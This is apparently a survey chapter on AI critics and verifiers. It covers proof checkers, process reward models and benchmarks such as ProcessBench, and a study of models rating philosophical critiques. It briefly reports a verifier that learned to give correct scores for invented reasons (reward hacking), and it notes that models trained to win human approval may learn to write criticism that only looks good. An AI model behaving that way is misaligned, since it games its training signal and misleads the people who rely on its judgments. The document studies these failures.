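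The larger difference appeared when Song combined reviews. One fresh Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%), while two fresh Claude reviews found 64 (42.7%). However, two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair. On the 29 texts with complete data, they found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a gap that chance could explain. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the mixed pair beat the two Claude reviews because it used different models or because GPT-5.4 is better at finding these errors.

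The overlap between reviewers suggests that using a different model helps, but not much. On average, two Claude sessions shared 52% of the errors that either of them found, while Claude and GPT-5.4 shared 46%. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the combined share of errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0%, leaving 42% that all three missed.

Song also tested whether these critics do better without the original request. F1 rose by 2.2 points for Gemini Pro and 3.0 for Flash, and fell by 0.2 for GPT-5.4. Song didn't test these differences for significance, and most of the gain for Flash disappears if failed calls count as reviews that found nothing. This evidence is too weak to justify hiding the request from a critic, because a critic needs the request to find some errors.

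These experiments on rounds and other developers' models all use the same 30 Korean texts and come from one author, who has since corrected some of the results.

### Separate verifiers in mathematics

Systems that write mathematical proofs are a harder test, because experts can grade the proofs that the verifier accepts. The verifiers described here read proofs written in ordinary language. *Turing Agent* (2026) distinguishes this from formal proof checking, in which a program confirms every step by fixed rules.

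Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found that a model asked to write and assess a proof in one response tended to call the proof correct, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They had trained the verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored 0, 0.5 or 1, and they then trained the proof writer to judge its own work by the same standard. In the finished system a single model does both jobs, so the verifier doesn't need different weights from the writer. Because the experiment changed the training as well as separating writing from checking, it can't show how much a fresh context contributed.

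For hard problems, the system begins with 64 proofs and checks each of them 64 times. It rewrites the best ones using the reported faults, and repeats this until a proof passes all 64 checks or it has completed 16 rounds. Experts credited it with complete solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 points out of 120, while the best human score was 90.

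Running many checks can catch flaws that a single check would probably miss. If each check has a 5% chance of detecting a certain flaw, at least one of 64 independent checks will detect it 96% of the time. A flaw that the model never detects will still pass all 64. False alarms also accumulate. If each check had a 5% chance of rejecting a sound proof, the proof would pass all 64 only 4% of the time, so requiring a proof to pass every check works only if the verifier almost never reports errors that aren't there.

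Aletheia runs a generator, a verifier and a reviser in a loop until the verifier approves a solution or the attempts run out. It scored 93% on 30 olympiad-level problems and beat the same underlying model without the loop, even when that model used more computation. The loop includes revision and different prompts as well as separate checking, so the gain can't be attributed to the verifier alone.

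The verifier's approval was a much less reliable sign of correctness on open research problems. Feng and colleagues ran an older version of Aletheia on 700 questions from the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. It returned 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians could definitively grade 200 of these and found 137 fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were technically correct but answered an unintended, often trivial, reading of the question. Only 13 correctly answered the question Erdős intended. In the 50 misread cases, the verifier accepted the generator's interpretation along with its proof.

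Even a good verifier can produce such a result. Suppose 70 of 700 proofs are right, and the verifier approves 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. It then approves 63 right proofs and 126 wrong ones, so two thirds of the proofs it approves are wrong. When the problems are harder, fewer proofs are right, so a larger share of the proofs the same verifier approves is wrong.

QED did better on this measure. In early attempts, An and colleagues used one model to write and check proofs in separate calls, and the verifier still missed subtle flaws. They then gave the verifier a stricter procedure. It first checks the problem statement, the completeness of the proof, every citation and the logical structure, and it examines individual steps only if the proof passes all of these checks. With GPT-5.5 writing and checking, the system produced 214 candidate proofs for research problems and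 approved 17, and experts accepted all 17. This suggests that the verifier's procedure matters at least as much as the choice of model. But 17 approvals is a small sample. Even if one approval in seven were wrong in the long run, 17 correct approvals in a row would occur about 7% of the time. An and colleagues also don't report how many of the 197 rejected proofs were sound.

Models still often miss errors in broader tests. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), the best model rejected an invalid proof and adequately explained the fault only 55.8% of the time. Models were better at accepting valid proofs.

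### The cost of false alarms

A critic's false alarms can make a text worse, whereas the errors it misses leave the text unchanged. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) classifies the reasons models gave for rejecting correct code. Some models enforced unstated requirements or predicted crashes without evidence. Others objected to extreme cases that the task didn't cover, or treated concerns about speed and style as errors. Critics from another developer may also wrongly deny that a feature or tool exists. Claims of this kind about Claude made up 136 of the 1,995 false alarms that Song counted from the GPT and Gemini reviewers.

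In Farrag's experiment, a single reviewer without the conversation reported 23 faults per document, all of which someone has to read, and about 18 of them matched no planted defect. Some of those 18, and some of Song's false alarms, were probably real defects that nobody had planted, which would make the true precision higher than the measured precision. The critic's severity ratings are little help in deciding what to read first. The GPT and Gemini reviewers rated 70% of the planted errors they found as major or critical, but also 55% of their false alarms. If a program passes every complaint to a model that revises the text, a false alarm can lead that model to make a correct passage wrong, as happened when GPT-3.5 reviewed its own answers.

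One remedy is to check the criticism before acting on it. Shao and colleagues realized that their verifier could earn full marks in training by giving a flawed proof the right score for invented reasons, so they trained a second judge to check whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. Adding this judge's ratings to the verifier's training raised the average quality of the verifier's reports from 0.85 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The same judge rated the reports' quality, so the improvement may be somewhat smaller than it looks. Still, confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one, because the report gives its location.

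Jin and colleagues narrow the check further. When a model has accepted an answer but reaches a different one when working without seeing it, they turn the disagreement into a small question about the image. A fresh instance answers that question without seeing either answer, and the result decides whether the acceptance stands. In a trial, this withdrew 2,809 wrong acceptances (24%) and 1,064 right ones (12%).

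A user can do something similar by giving each complaint to another new session, along with the relevant passage and the original request, and asking whether the fault is real. The session can check a complaint about a wrong sum by redoing the calculation. If the complaint is that the argument about the ashes considers only harm, the session can confirm that it does, but whether that is a fault is a conceptual question.

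## How does step-level verification find the first wrong step?

A step-level verifier returns only the position of the first wrong step, or reports that it found none, whereas a critic that reads a finished text returns a list of faults. A program can use that position to keep the steps before it and have the model redo the rest. Nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics, where experts usually agree on whether a step is right.

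### Why verifiers look for the first error

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, print a solution that shows why later errors are hard to count. The problem asks for the whole number *n* between 0 and 180 for which cos *n*° = cos 568°. The solution goes roughly like this:

1. Cosine repeats every 360°.
2. 568 − 360 = 208, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
3. Since cos θ = cos(180° − θ), cos 208° = cos(−28°).
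4. Since cos(−θ) = cos θ, cos(−28°) = cos 28°, which points to *n* = 28.

The rule in step 3 is false because its two sides have opposite signs. The right answer is 152. Step 4 applies a true rule to a wrong result, so some annotators would label it correct and others wrong, and neither label gives useful information about the solution.

Researchers avoid the dispute by judging prefixes instead of single steps. A prefix is the question together with the first *t* steps. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, set yₜ = 1 if the prefix contains an error and yₜ = 0 if it doesn't. A step is an error if its conclusion is false or doesn't follow from what came before. Adding steps can't remove an error from a prefix, so

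yₜ₊₁ ≥ yₜ

and a whole chain of *T* steps is wrong exactly when the largest of y₁, …, y_T is 1. For the cosine solution the sequence is 0, 0, 1, 1. Such a sequence can change only once, so the position of the first error contains all the information in it. The definition counts a chain as wrong even if a later step repairs the mistake.

A right final answer doesn't guarantee right steps. Zheng and colleagues had experts check solutions by open models from 2024. Among solutions with the right final answer, the share containing a wrong step was 3.5% on the school problems of GSM8K, 18.8% on the competition problems of MATH, and 32.2% and 51.8% on two sets of olympiad-level problems. The share rose steeply with difficulty, though newer models may do better.

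This is the main argument for process reward models over outcome reward models, which learn only from final answers and so learn to approve solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) made the best-known comparison. In a controlled test, they trained small verifiers on identical solutions and varied only the labels. Verifiers trained on step labels chose correct solutions clearly more often than those trained on one label per solution. A larger verifier supplied the step labels in this test because human labels would have cost too much.

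### Three sources of step labels

*Human annotation* is the most direct source of step labels. To build the PRM800K dataset, Lightman and colleagues had people mark steps as positive, negative or neutral (for ambiguous cases). The dataset contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. For nearly all solutions, the labellers stopped at the first negative step. They mostly saw solutions with a wrong final answer but a high score from the current verifier, since these contain mistakes that the verifier misses.

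To qualify, labellers had to match the researchers' own labels on at least 75% of a set of test questions. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, infer from this that up to a quarter of the labels may be wrong. The error rate could be well below that, because most labellers may have scored above the minimum.

*Sampled continuations* replace the labellers with a program and a reference answer. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) introduced this approach for process reward models. The program cuts a solution after step *t*, has a model finish it several times, and checks the final answers. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) writes the score of a step as

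cₜ = continuations from step *t* that reach the reference answer / all continuations from step *t*

Suppose 6 of 8 continuations from step three reach the reference answer, but only 1 of 8 from step four does. The scores are 0.75 and 0.125, so step four looks like the first error. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because if the success rate were still 75% after step four, fewer than one in 2,000 sets of eight continuations would have one success or none.

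Even so, the drop doesn't prove that step four is wrong. The step may be correct but lead to a long calculation that the model usually gets wrong. The one success doesn't prove that the step is right either, because that continuation may have corrected the mistake or reached the answer by luck. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (2024) includes a chain that gives 3 × 51,290 as 153,770 instead of 153,870. A continuation from there can still reach the right total if it redoes the multiplication.

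The label also depends on how many continuations must succeed for a step to pass. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried several cut-offs in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* and got the best verifiers by passing a step if any of its eight continuations succeeded. Step four passes under this rule. But if continuations from it succeed only one time in eight on average, all eight will fail 34% of the time, so a second run could well label the same step as wrong.

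Sampling from every step takes a lot of compute, but a binary search needs less. The program first samples from the middle of the solution. If any continuation succeeds, the program looks for the error in the second half, and otherwise in the first. In a solution of 16 steps, this takes about four rounds of sampling instead of 16. However, if a continuation from the midpoint succeeds by luck despite an earlier error, the program searches the wrong half.

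*A model acting as judge* reads the solution and marks each step directly. This needs no labellers or continuations, but any error the judge tends to overlook becomes a wrong label.

### Scoring and generating verifiers

A scoring verifier estimates, at the end of each step, the probability that the solution is right so far. Researchers usually build one by replacing the part of a language model that predicts the next token with a small network that outputs this estimate. The verifier scores every step in a single pass through the solution, so checking takes little compute.

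A generating verifier writes its verdicts as text. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains one version that writes only "correct" or "incorrect" for each step, and another that writes out its reasoning before each verdict. Written reasoning uses more tokens but lets the model calculate. On the cosine problem, an open reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, tested the suspicious rule on an angle of 30°. It found that cos 150° is the negative of cos 30°, and correctly named step 3 as the first error. Any general model can do this with a suitable prompt. Specially trained generating verifiers may also need less data than scoring verifiers. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that ThinkPRM, which writes out its checks, needs far fewer step labels than they do.

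### ProcessBench

Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench to measure how well verifiers find the first error. It has 3,400 solutions by 12 open models to problems from GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Three experts with doctoral-level training first looked for the earliest error in each solution. If they disagreed, up to two more joined, and Zheng and colleagues discarded the solution unless three agreed on the step. This removed about 30% of the solutions, so the benchmark leaves out many cases on which experts differ. The experts had a reference solution for each problem, which the verifiers don't get.

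A verifier gets credit for a flawed solution only if it identifies the first wrong step, and for a sound one only if it reports no error. The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of the verifier's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, the same formula used to combine a critic's precision and recall.

A verifier that is right on 60% of flawed solutions and 90% of sound ones has an F1 score of 2 · 60 · 90 / 150 = 72%, slightly below the plain average of 75%. The difference grows when a verifier approves nearly everything. One of Zhang and colleagues' models, trained on the Math-Shepherd data, was right on 95% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions but only 4% of the flawed ones. Its F1 score is 7.7%, although the plain average would be almost 50%.

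### How noisy are the labels?

*Math-Shepherd* reported that its automatic labels correlate strongly with human ones. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2025 by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on each kind of label and evaluating the resulting models on ProcessBench. The table gives their F1 scores.

| Source of labels | Training examples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
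|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 62.5% | 31.6% | 13.7% | 7.7% | 28.9% |
| Continuations (new data) | 860,000 | 74.0% | 47.3% | 19.4% | 19.8% | 40.1% |
| Model as judge | 860,000 | 60.9% | 49.5% | 39.4% | 36.1% | 46.5% |
| Human annotation (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2% | 62.6% | 50.7% | 44.3% | 56.5% |

Human labels did best on average with the fewest examples. They also generalized to the olympiad sets, although PRM800K covers only MATH problems. The new continuation labels and the judge's labels are for the same solutions, so those two rows can be compared fairly, but the human labels are for different ones.

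Continuation labels worked best on GSM8K but failed on the hard sets. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to continuations measuring whether the model is likely to reach the answer from a given point, rather than whether the last step is correct. The two mostly coincide on easy problems, but on hard ones the model often fails after a correct step and sometimes succeeds after a wrong one.

The two kinds of automatic label also led to different mistakes. On OlympiadBench, the verifier trained on the new continuation labels accepted only 41% of the error-free solutions. The one trained on the judge's labels accepted 97% but located only 25% of the errors. Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions, about 40% of the total, for which both methods placed the first error at the same step. A verifier trained on these did about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. With a larger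 filtered dataset, their final models averaged 73.5% with 7 billion parameters and 78.3% with 72 billion.

### Training with fewer labels

Several methods from 2026 try to avoid step labels or use fewer of them. Jia and colleagues use only final answers, so their training has to work out which step deserves the blame for a wrong one. Taking the highest error probability in the chain as the verdict on the whole, as the definition suggests, failed in practice. The model gave informative scores only at the last step and so turned into an outcome reward model. Jia and colleagues instead use a weighted average in which steps with a higher error probability count for more:

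P(chain wrong) = Σₜ wₜpₜ, with wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α)

Here pₜ is the predicted probability that the prefix up to step *t* contains an error, and α controls how strongly the average favours the most suspicious steps. The result was an average F1 of 40.2%, compared with 27.8% for continuation labels on the same solutions and base model.

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, use neither step labels nor reference answers. For every possible position *j* of the first error, a program inserts a plus sign after each earlier step and a minus sign after step *j*. It then adds up the log probabilities that a language model gives to these signs:

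S(j) = log pⱼ⁻ + Σₜ₍ₜ<ⱼ₎ log pₜ⁺

The program does this for several solutions in one prompt, which makes the scores more reliable. It also trains the verifier to pick positions with high scores. On Omni-MATH, F1 rose to 39.8%, from 26.6% when the same base model judged each solution separately.

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, train a verifier on step labels from a fifth of PRM800K, combined with plentiful final-answer labels. The verifier estimates how likely each step is to break a sound chain or repair a broken one, so the final answer also provides information about earlier steps. It scored 65.8% on ProcessBench, compared with 58.3% when trained on the step labels alone and 56.2% on the final-answer labels alone.

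Pisano and Navigli obtain about a million exact labels from planning puzzles, where a program can compute whether a move is possible and whether the goal can still be reached. Adding these labels to PRM800K or Math-Shepherd improved verifiers both in mathematics and in other domains.

The next table compares the results of verifiers from these methods and earlier ones. The base models differ in size and age, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

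| Verifier | Training signal | Average F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, OpenAI (2024) | none specific: a prompt to check steps | 87.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 72B | continuations and judge in agreement | 78.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (2024) | none specific: a prompt to check steps | 71.5% |
| Gan and colleagues, 4B | a fifth of PRM800K, final answers | 65.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 7B | PRM800K | 56.5% |
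| Gadetsky and colleagues, 14B | the base model's own probabilities | 48.4% |
| Jia and colleagues, 7B | final answers | 40.2% |

The highest score came from a 2024 general reasoning model that was not trained on ProcessBench's task. Companies have since released far stronger models, and *Reasoning Jury* (2026) describes two of the four problem sets as effectively saturated. It adds that even the harder sets have been public so long that models may have memorised their solutions. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) still calls finding the earliest error difficult for strong verifiers, but it bases this on ProcessBench and a 2025 benchmark.

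Harder tests have followed. *Hard2Verify* (2025) uses recent olympiad problems, most of which need open-ended answers, and solutions by leading models, which are longer and contain subtler mistakes. It marks every step that builds on an error as wrong, which amounts to judging prefixes. *PRIME* (2026) covers mathematics and engineering. On this benchmark, verifiers that examined the reasoning clearly outperformed those that looked only at the outcome, and strong general models could tell valid reasoning from lucky guesses without special training. A prompt to check each step is therefore the obvious starting point for someone with access to such a model, and a trained scorer is mainly useful for checking thousands of chains with less compute.

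### Ranking finished chains

To choose among several chains, a program has to combine each chain's step scores into one number. It can use the minimum, on the idea that a chain is only as reliable as its least reliable step. A chain with step scores of 0.98, 0.95, 0.30 and 0.90 then scores 0.30 and ranks below any chain whose lowest step score is higher.

Lightman and colleagues multiplied the scores instead, which gives 0.25 here and can be read as the probability that every step is right. But multiplying penalises long chains. Twenty steps at 0.97 give a product of 0.54, while three steps at 0.97 and a doubtful one at 0.62 give 0.57, so the product ranks the short chain higher even though its minimum is lower. The choice made little difference in their experiment. When they selected from 1,860 solutions per problem, they solved 78.2% of a set of MATH problems using the product and 77.6%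 using the minimum.

Zhang and colleagues found that, for verifiers trained on continuations, the last step's score works better than either. Each score estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, and the last one takes the whole chain into account. They also found that several published process reward models gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. These models were largely scoring the answer rather than the steps they were meant to score.

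Ranking chains with a reward model beat majority voting in Lightman and colleagues' experiments. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 chains per question, the process reward model picked the right answer 72.9% of the time, the outcome reward model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

Later results are less favourable to verifiers. Zhang and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model write eight chains per problem for seven benchmarks. On average, the vote was right 66.2% of the time, and the verifier trained on human labels chose a right answer 64.9% of the time. Their best verifier reached 69.3%, and perfect selection would have reached 74.7%. A process reward model also did slightly worse than a vote on MATH-500 in Liu's panel experiment.

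The benefit seems to depend on how good the chains already are. Jia and colleagues used a verifier to rank 64 chains per problem on MATH-500. It improved on the vote by 12.6 points for the weakest of three models (from 22.8% to 35.4%), 4.6 points for a better one and 0.8 points for the best. When the vote already finds most of the correct answers a model can reach, a verifier can add little and can even lower accuracy.

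How well a verifier finds errors is also a poor guide to how well it ranks solutions. Of the three types, the verifier trained on human labels was the best on ProcessBench and the worst at choosing among eight chains, though the differences in ranking were small. Part of the reason is that the ranking test grades only final answers, so a verifier loses a point when it correctly rejects a solution that contains a wrong step but happens to reach the right answer.

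### Cutting a chain at the error

Once the verifier has identified the first wrong step, a program can delete that step and everything after it, then have the model continue from the remaining steps. In the example with eight continuations, cutting after step three gives each new attempt a 75% chance of reaching the right answer, compared with 12.5% if step four is kept.

Cutting removes the wrong text, whereas a warning that a draft is wrong often left much of the harm in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. But if the verifier picks a step after the first error, the error remains in the context of every new continuation. Cutting one step too early only means redoing a sound step, so when two steps are in doubt, it is safer to cut at the earlier one.

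How much work a cut saves depends on where the first error occurs. In ProcessBench, solutions had between five and nine steps on average, and a large share of first errors fell within the first four to six steps. Cutting chains like these often discards much of the solution, which is close to starting again.

Beam search applies the same idea while the model is still writing the chain. Gan and colleagues kept four partial chains at a time, extended each by one step in 4, 8 or 12 different ways, and used a verifier to pick the best four. With a small Qwen3 model writing the steps, accuracy on MATH-500 was 76.0% to 79.8% with their own verifier and 59.8% to 62.3% with a verifier trained on the same step labels in the standard way. A single chain from the same model, without search, was right 65.8% of the time.

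The standard verifier was much better at ranking finished chains, where it reached 76.0% with the same model. Verifier errors do more harm in search because the verifier intervenes at every step, and a sound partial chain that it drops is lost. When the verifier's quality is unknown, it is therefore safer to rank finished chains than to prune partial ones.

### The verifier still reads the earlier steps

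A verifier needs steps 1 to 4 to judge step 5, because step 5 builds on them. It therefore lacks the clean context of an independent re-derivation. If it accepts the false cosine rule in step 3, it will find nothing wrong with step 4. Any independence it has must come from its training or instructions.

Lightman and colleagues built both the model that wrote the solutions and the large verifier from GPT-4, so the two began with the same weights. Human labels taught the verifier to catch the other model's mistakes, but it still missed some plausible ones. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. The task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The verifier approved a solution that counted five favourable outcomes out of 30, one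 per colour, for a probability of 1/6. But after Alice's move, Bob's bag holds two balls of the colour she moved, so there are ten favourable outcomes and the probability is 1/3.

Gadetsky and colleagues' verifier uses the least outside information, because its training signal comes from the base model's own probabilities. Their method can make the model's judgments more consistent, but there is little reason to expect it to expose an incorrect step that the model consistently rates as correct. Reference answers add outside information, but only about a chain's final answer.

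How well a general model checks steps depends on its instructions. In QED, a stricter checking procedure seems to have helped a verifier that ran on the same model as the writer. A user can also hide the step under review. A new session receives the question and the steps accepted so far, works out the next result itself, and only then compares it with the chain's version. The hidden step can't influence that result, but any mistake in the accepted steps still can.

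## Can models judge and write good philosophical criticism?

Critics and verifiers are useful only if finding a fault in a piece of reasoning is easier than avoiding it. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, a 2022 essay on OpenAI's plans for using AI in safety research, states the general assumption that evaluation is easier than generation. Leike's 2023 talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* supports it with examples. Computer scientists believe that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Spectators can see who is winning a match they could never compete in, and people can choose a smartphone without being able to build one. Leike grants that there are exceptions, and philosophy may be one of them.

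### Is philosophy easier to judge than to produce?

Leike's examples all come with a test. A proposed solution either satisfies the problem's conditions or doesn't, a match has a score, and the buyer's own preference decides which phone is best. A philosophical argument has no such test, so readers can only judge it by thinking it through, which is also how its author produced it.

This helps bad arguments survive. Geologists who accepted plate tectonics early could keep collecting more direct evidence until the doubters gave in. A philosopher who spots a mistake can only offer another argument, and anyone who doesn't find it convincing can carry on as before. A charismatic manifesto can therefore persuade many readers and be very hard to refute even if it is wrong. That is much harder to do with a false claim about a theorem or a set of measurements.

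A clean report is also harder to check than a complaint. If a critic objects that an argument overlooks some consideration, the reader can think about whether it matters, but if the critic finds nothing missing, the reader has nothing in particular to examine. On a mathematics benchmark, researchers can compare the clean report with a list of errors that experts found, but most philosophical texts have no such list. Training may add to the problem, because a model rewarded for criticism that human judges approve of may learn to write whatever looks good to them. A test on easy questions wouldn't distinguish such criticism from good criticism, because the judges are usually right about those questions.

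There are also reasons for optimism. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* argues that AI could do philosophy quickly because philosophy doesn't require contact with the physical world, and that a machine can plausibly imitate whatever allows humans to know things about philosophy. This argument is about what AI might eventually do, so it doesn't help anyone decide whether to trust a particular model today. A more immediate reason is that some philosophical mistakes are hard to notice but obvious once somebody points them out. For those, judging a criticism is easier than thinking of it.

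Whether models can judge such criticism, and whether they can write it, are separate questions, and researchers have tested both.

### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Cooper and colleagues built their dataset of rated arguments to test models as judges. They say people can agree about arguments more easily than about conclusions, and cite as evidence philosophy textbooks, which mostly teach arguments. Few large debates in philosophy have ended, but both sides usually accept that certain arguments are important.

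They also think it helps to score an argument's qualities separately. The objection to utilitarianism from infinite amounts of well-being is hard to dispute but concerns only a small part of the theory. Another objection is that utilitarianism clashes with common intuitions about cases such as the trolley problem, where people object to some ways of killing one person to save five but not to others. This objection concerns the core of the theory, but it will always depend on those intuitions. If each argument received only one grade, the two objections might get the same one.

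The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 positions. Each position is a text that argues for a view in ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind, politics, AI safety or another field. Cooper and colleagues adapted many of the positions from books, blogs and magazines, and models wrote about half of the critiques. The raters gave each critique seven scores between 0 and 1. *Centrality* measures how much weaker the position would be if the claims under attack were false, and *strength* measures how far the critique refutes those claims. *Correctness* is the share of the critique that is true. The other four scores cover clarity, irrelevant material, keeping to a single issue, and overall quality. Scoring a short position and critique took 5 to 15 minutes.

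The overall score starts from a product:

share of the position refuted = centrality × strength

A product of 0.25 means that a reader who found the position fully convincing should become a quarter less confident in it. Suppose a position offers two independent reasons for a conclusion, each with a 50% chance of being true, and either would establish the conclusion. The conclusion then has a 75% chance of being true. A critique that completely refutes one reason lowers this to 50%, a loss of one third, so its centrality is about 1/3 and its strength is 1.

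Raters often disagree on the two scores but agree on their product, the overall score. For example, one critique is that under approval voting, where people may vote for as many candidates as they like, a voter who likes two candidates almost equally may still have a strategic reason to vote for only one. Four raters gave this critique strengths between 0.55 and 0.94 but overall scores between 0.27 and 0.35. Cooper and colleagues therefore compare raters on the product rather than on its two factors.

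Under the scoring rules, a complaint that a position doesn't justify its claims scores zero unless it specifies which claims, and an appeal to what most philosophers think adds nothing to a critique's strength. Suppose a critic of the argument about the ashes writes only that the argument never defends its assumption that harm is all that matters. This critique has high centrality, because the argument fails without the assumption, but low strength, unless the assumption is obviously suspect. The critic could strengthen the critique by giving a reason to reject the assumption, such as a case in which a harmless betrayal still seems wrong.

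### The Aunt Dahlia example

One position in the dataset claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, which many philosophers consider impossible. It runs roughly like this:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The conclusion follows from the premises. According to the position, both premises are factual, because one is about what a person believes and the other is about whether her beliefs are true.

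A bad critique of this argument is that premise 1 already contains an "ought". The word does occur there, but only as part of a claim about what someone believes. An astronomer can accept that Aunt Dahlia believes the moon is made of cheese, and someone who thinks that nobody has any moral obligations could likewise accept premise 1.

A good critique points out that premise 2 makes a moral claim, so the argument doesn't start from facts alone. For the argument to work, that premise has to imply that whenever Aunt Dahlia believes people ought to do something, they ought to do it.

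Three people gave the good critique overall scores of 0.95, 1 and 1, and the bad one 0, 0 and 0.05. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave the bad critique 0.9 overall, 0.9 for strength and full marks for correctness. To explain its scores, the model wrote that premise 1 describes a belief, which is why the critique fails, but then wrote that the premise "smuggles in normative content" and that this was a well-known fallacy.

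Cooper and colleagues chose one of the model's largest mistakes in the dataset, but they consider it a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong verdict without much thought. When they added worked examples to the prompt, models reasoned more thoroughly and avoided some of these failures. The bad critique also resembles a standard reply to attempts to derive an "ought" from an "is", and that reply is often correct. If the resemblance misled the model, further samples from the same model would probably share the bias and repeat the mistake. This is a guess, because Cooper and colleagues print only one response.

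### How close do models come to the human raters?

Cooper and colleagues compared models on pairs of critiques of the same position. A model's loss on a pair is zero if it puts the two critiques in the same order as the human rater. If it reverses them, the loss is the difference between the human's two overall scores, and if it scores them equally, the loss is half that difference. Reversing critiques that the human scored 0.45 and 0.43 therefore gives a loss of only 0.02, whereas reversing the good and bad critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument can give a loss of 1. The table shows the average loss of some of the models across 856 pairs.

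| Judge | Average loss |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.127 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 |
| Random scores | 0.173 |

Most of these figures are uncertain by about ±0.02, so the order of the top few could easily change. But newer and larger models are clearly better judges in general. Cooper and colleagues had seen reasons to expect otherwise, because training a model to please its users could weaken its judgment, and safety training could make it less willing to question widely accepted ideas.

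To find out how much room for improvement was left, they compared GPT-5 with people. This comparison uses a measure that takes most of the scores into account:

loss = 0.5·|Δ overall| + 0.2·|Δ (centrality × strength)| + 0.1·|Δ correctness| + 0.1·|Δ clarity| + 0.05·|Δ irrelevant material| + 0.05·|Δ single issue|

Here Δ is the difference between two raters' scores. If the human found a critique very unclear, only clarity and overall quality count toward the loss. The loss between Claude Opus 4 and Emery Cooper, the main rater, on the bad Aunt Dahlia critique is 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.73, compared with 0.045 between Cooper and the rater who gave the critique 0.05 overall.

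Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, so the comparison measures how far other people's ratings differ from her first ones. Each row of the table covers the critiques that she and one colleague both rated.

| Second rater | Critiques | Colleague's loss | GPT-5's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |

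GPT-5 was 28% to 50% further from Cooper than each of the three colleagues was. Cooper and colleagues conclude that the best models of 2025 were starting to approach expert performance.

The size of this gap depends partly on how the researchers built the dataset. They included some model-written critiques because the best model judges disagreed about them or wrongly rated them highly, which makes the test harder for models than an ordinary selection would. Other features make the test easier, since model-written critiques are disproportionately weak and the long critiques written by the researchers are almost always strong. Cooper and colleagues suspect that a model could do well just by recognizing the style.

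#### What happened when the raters talked

To examine human agreement more closely, four people rated the same 52 critiques without seeing one another's scores, and two more rated some of them. They then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their differences. They were to change a score only because of a point about the argument itself, not because others disagreed. Each rater's average distance from the group's final average was between 0.081 and 0.127 before the discussion and between 0.058 and 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5's was 0.169.

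Discussion tends to bring people's scores closer together even when nobody has a good reason to change theirs, and the average includes each rater's final scores. The scores raters gave before discussion are therefore fairer evidence, and even those were closer to the average than GPT-5's. The raters also largely agreed about the strength of one critique, although they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct. Cooper and colleagues hoped for this when they chose to rate arguments instead of conclusions.

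Most of the large disagreements came from different readings of the text, and discussion resolved nearly all of them, leaving three. One concerned a critique of the position that poverty doesn't make anyone less free because only interference by other people can do that. The critique compares a person born without legs with a person whose government removes their legs just after birth. The objection is that both live under the same constraint, so it is odd to call only the second one unfree. The overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how convincing each rater found the comparison. Rating an argument that rests on an intuition like this is close to rating its conclusion.

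Cooper also rechecked most of her own ratings before seeing other people's, which reduced her average distance from the final group average from 0.123 to 0.077. She could consult the best models' judgments while rechecking, but felt that they helped little compared with looking again. By contrast, the 2023 models that reviewed their own mathematics answers became less accurate.

The main limitation is that only six raters produced all the scores, and one of them produced almost two thirds. A model that disagrees with Cooper loses points even when the model is right. If the raters share an assumption, models that apply it score higher, and agreement among the raters would not reveal this. Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have given different results.

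### Longer reasoning made little difference

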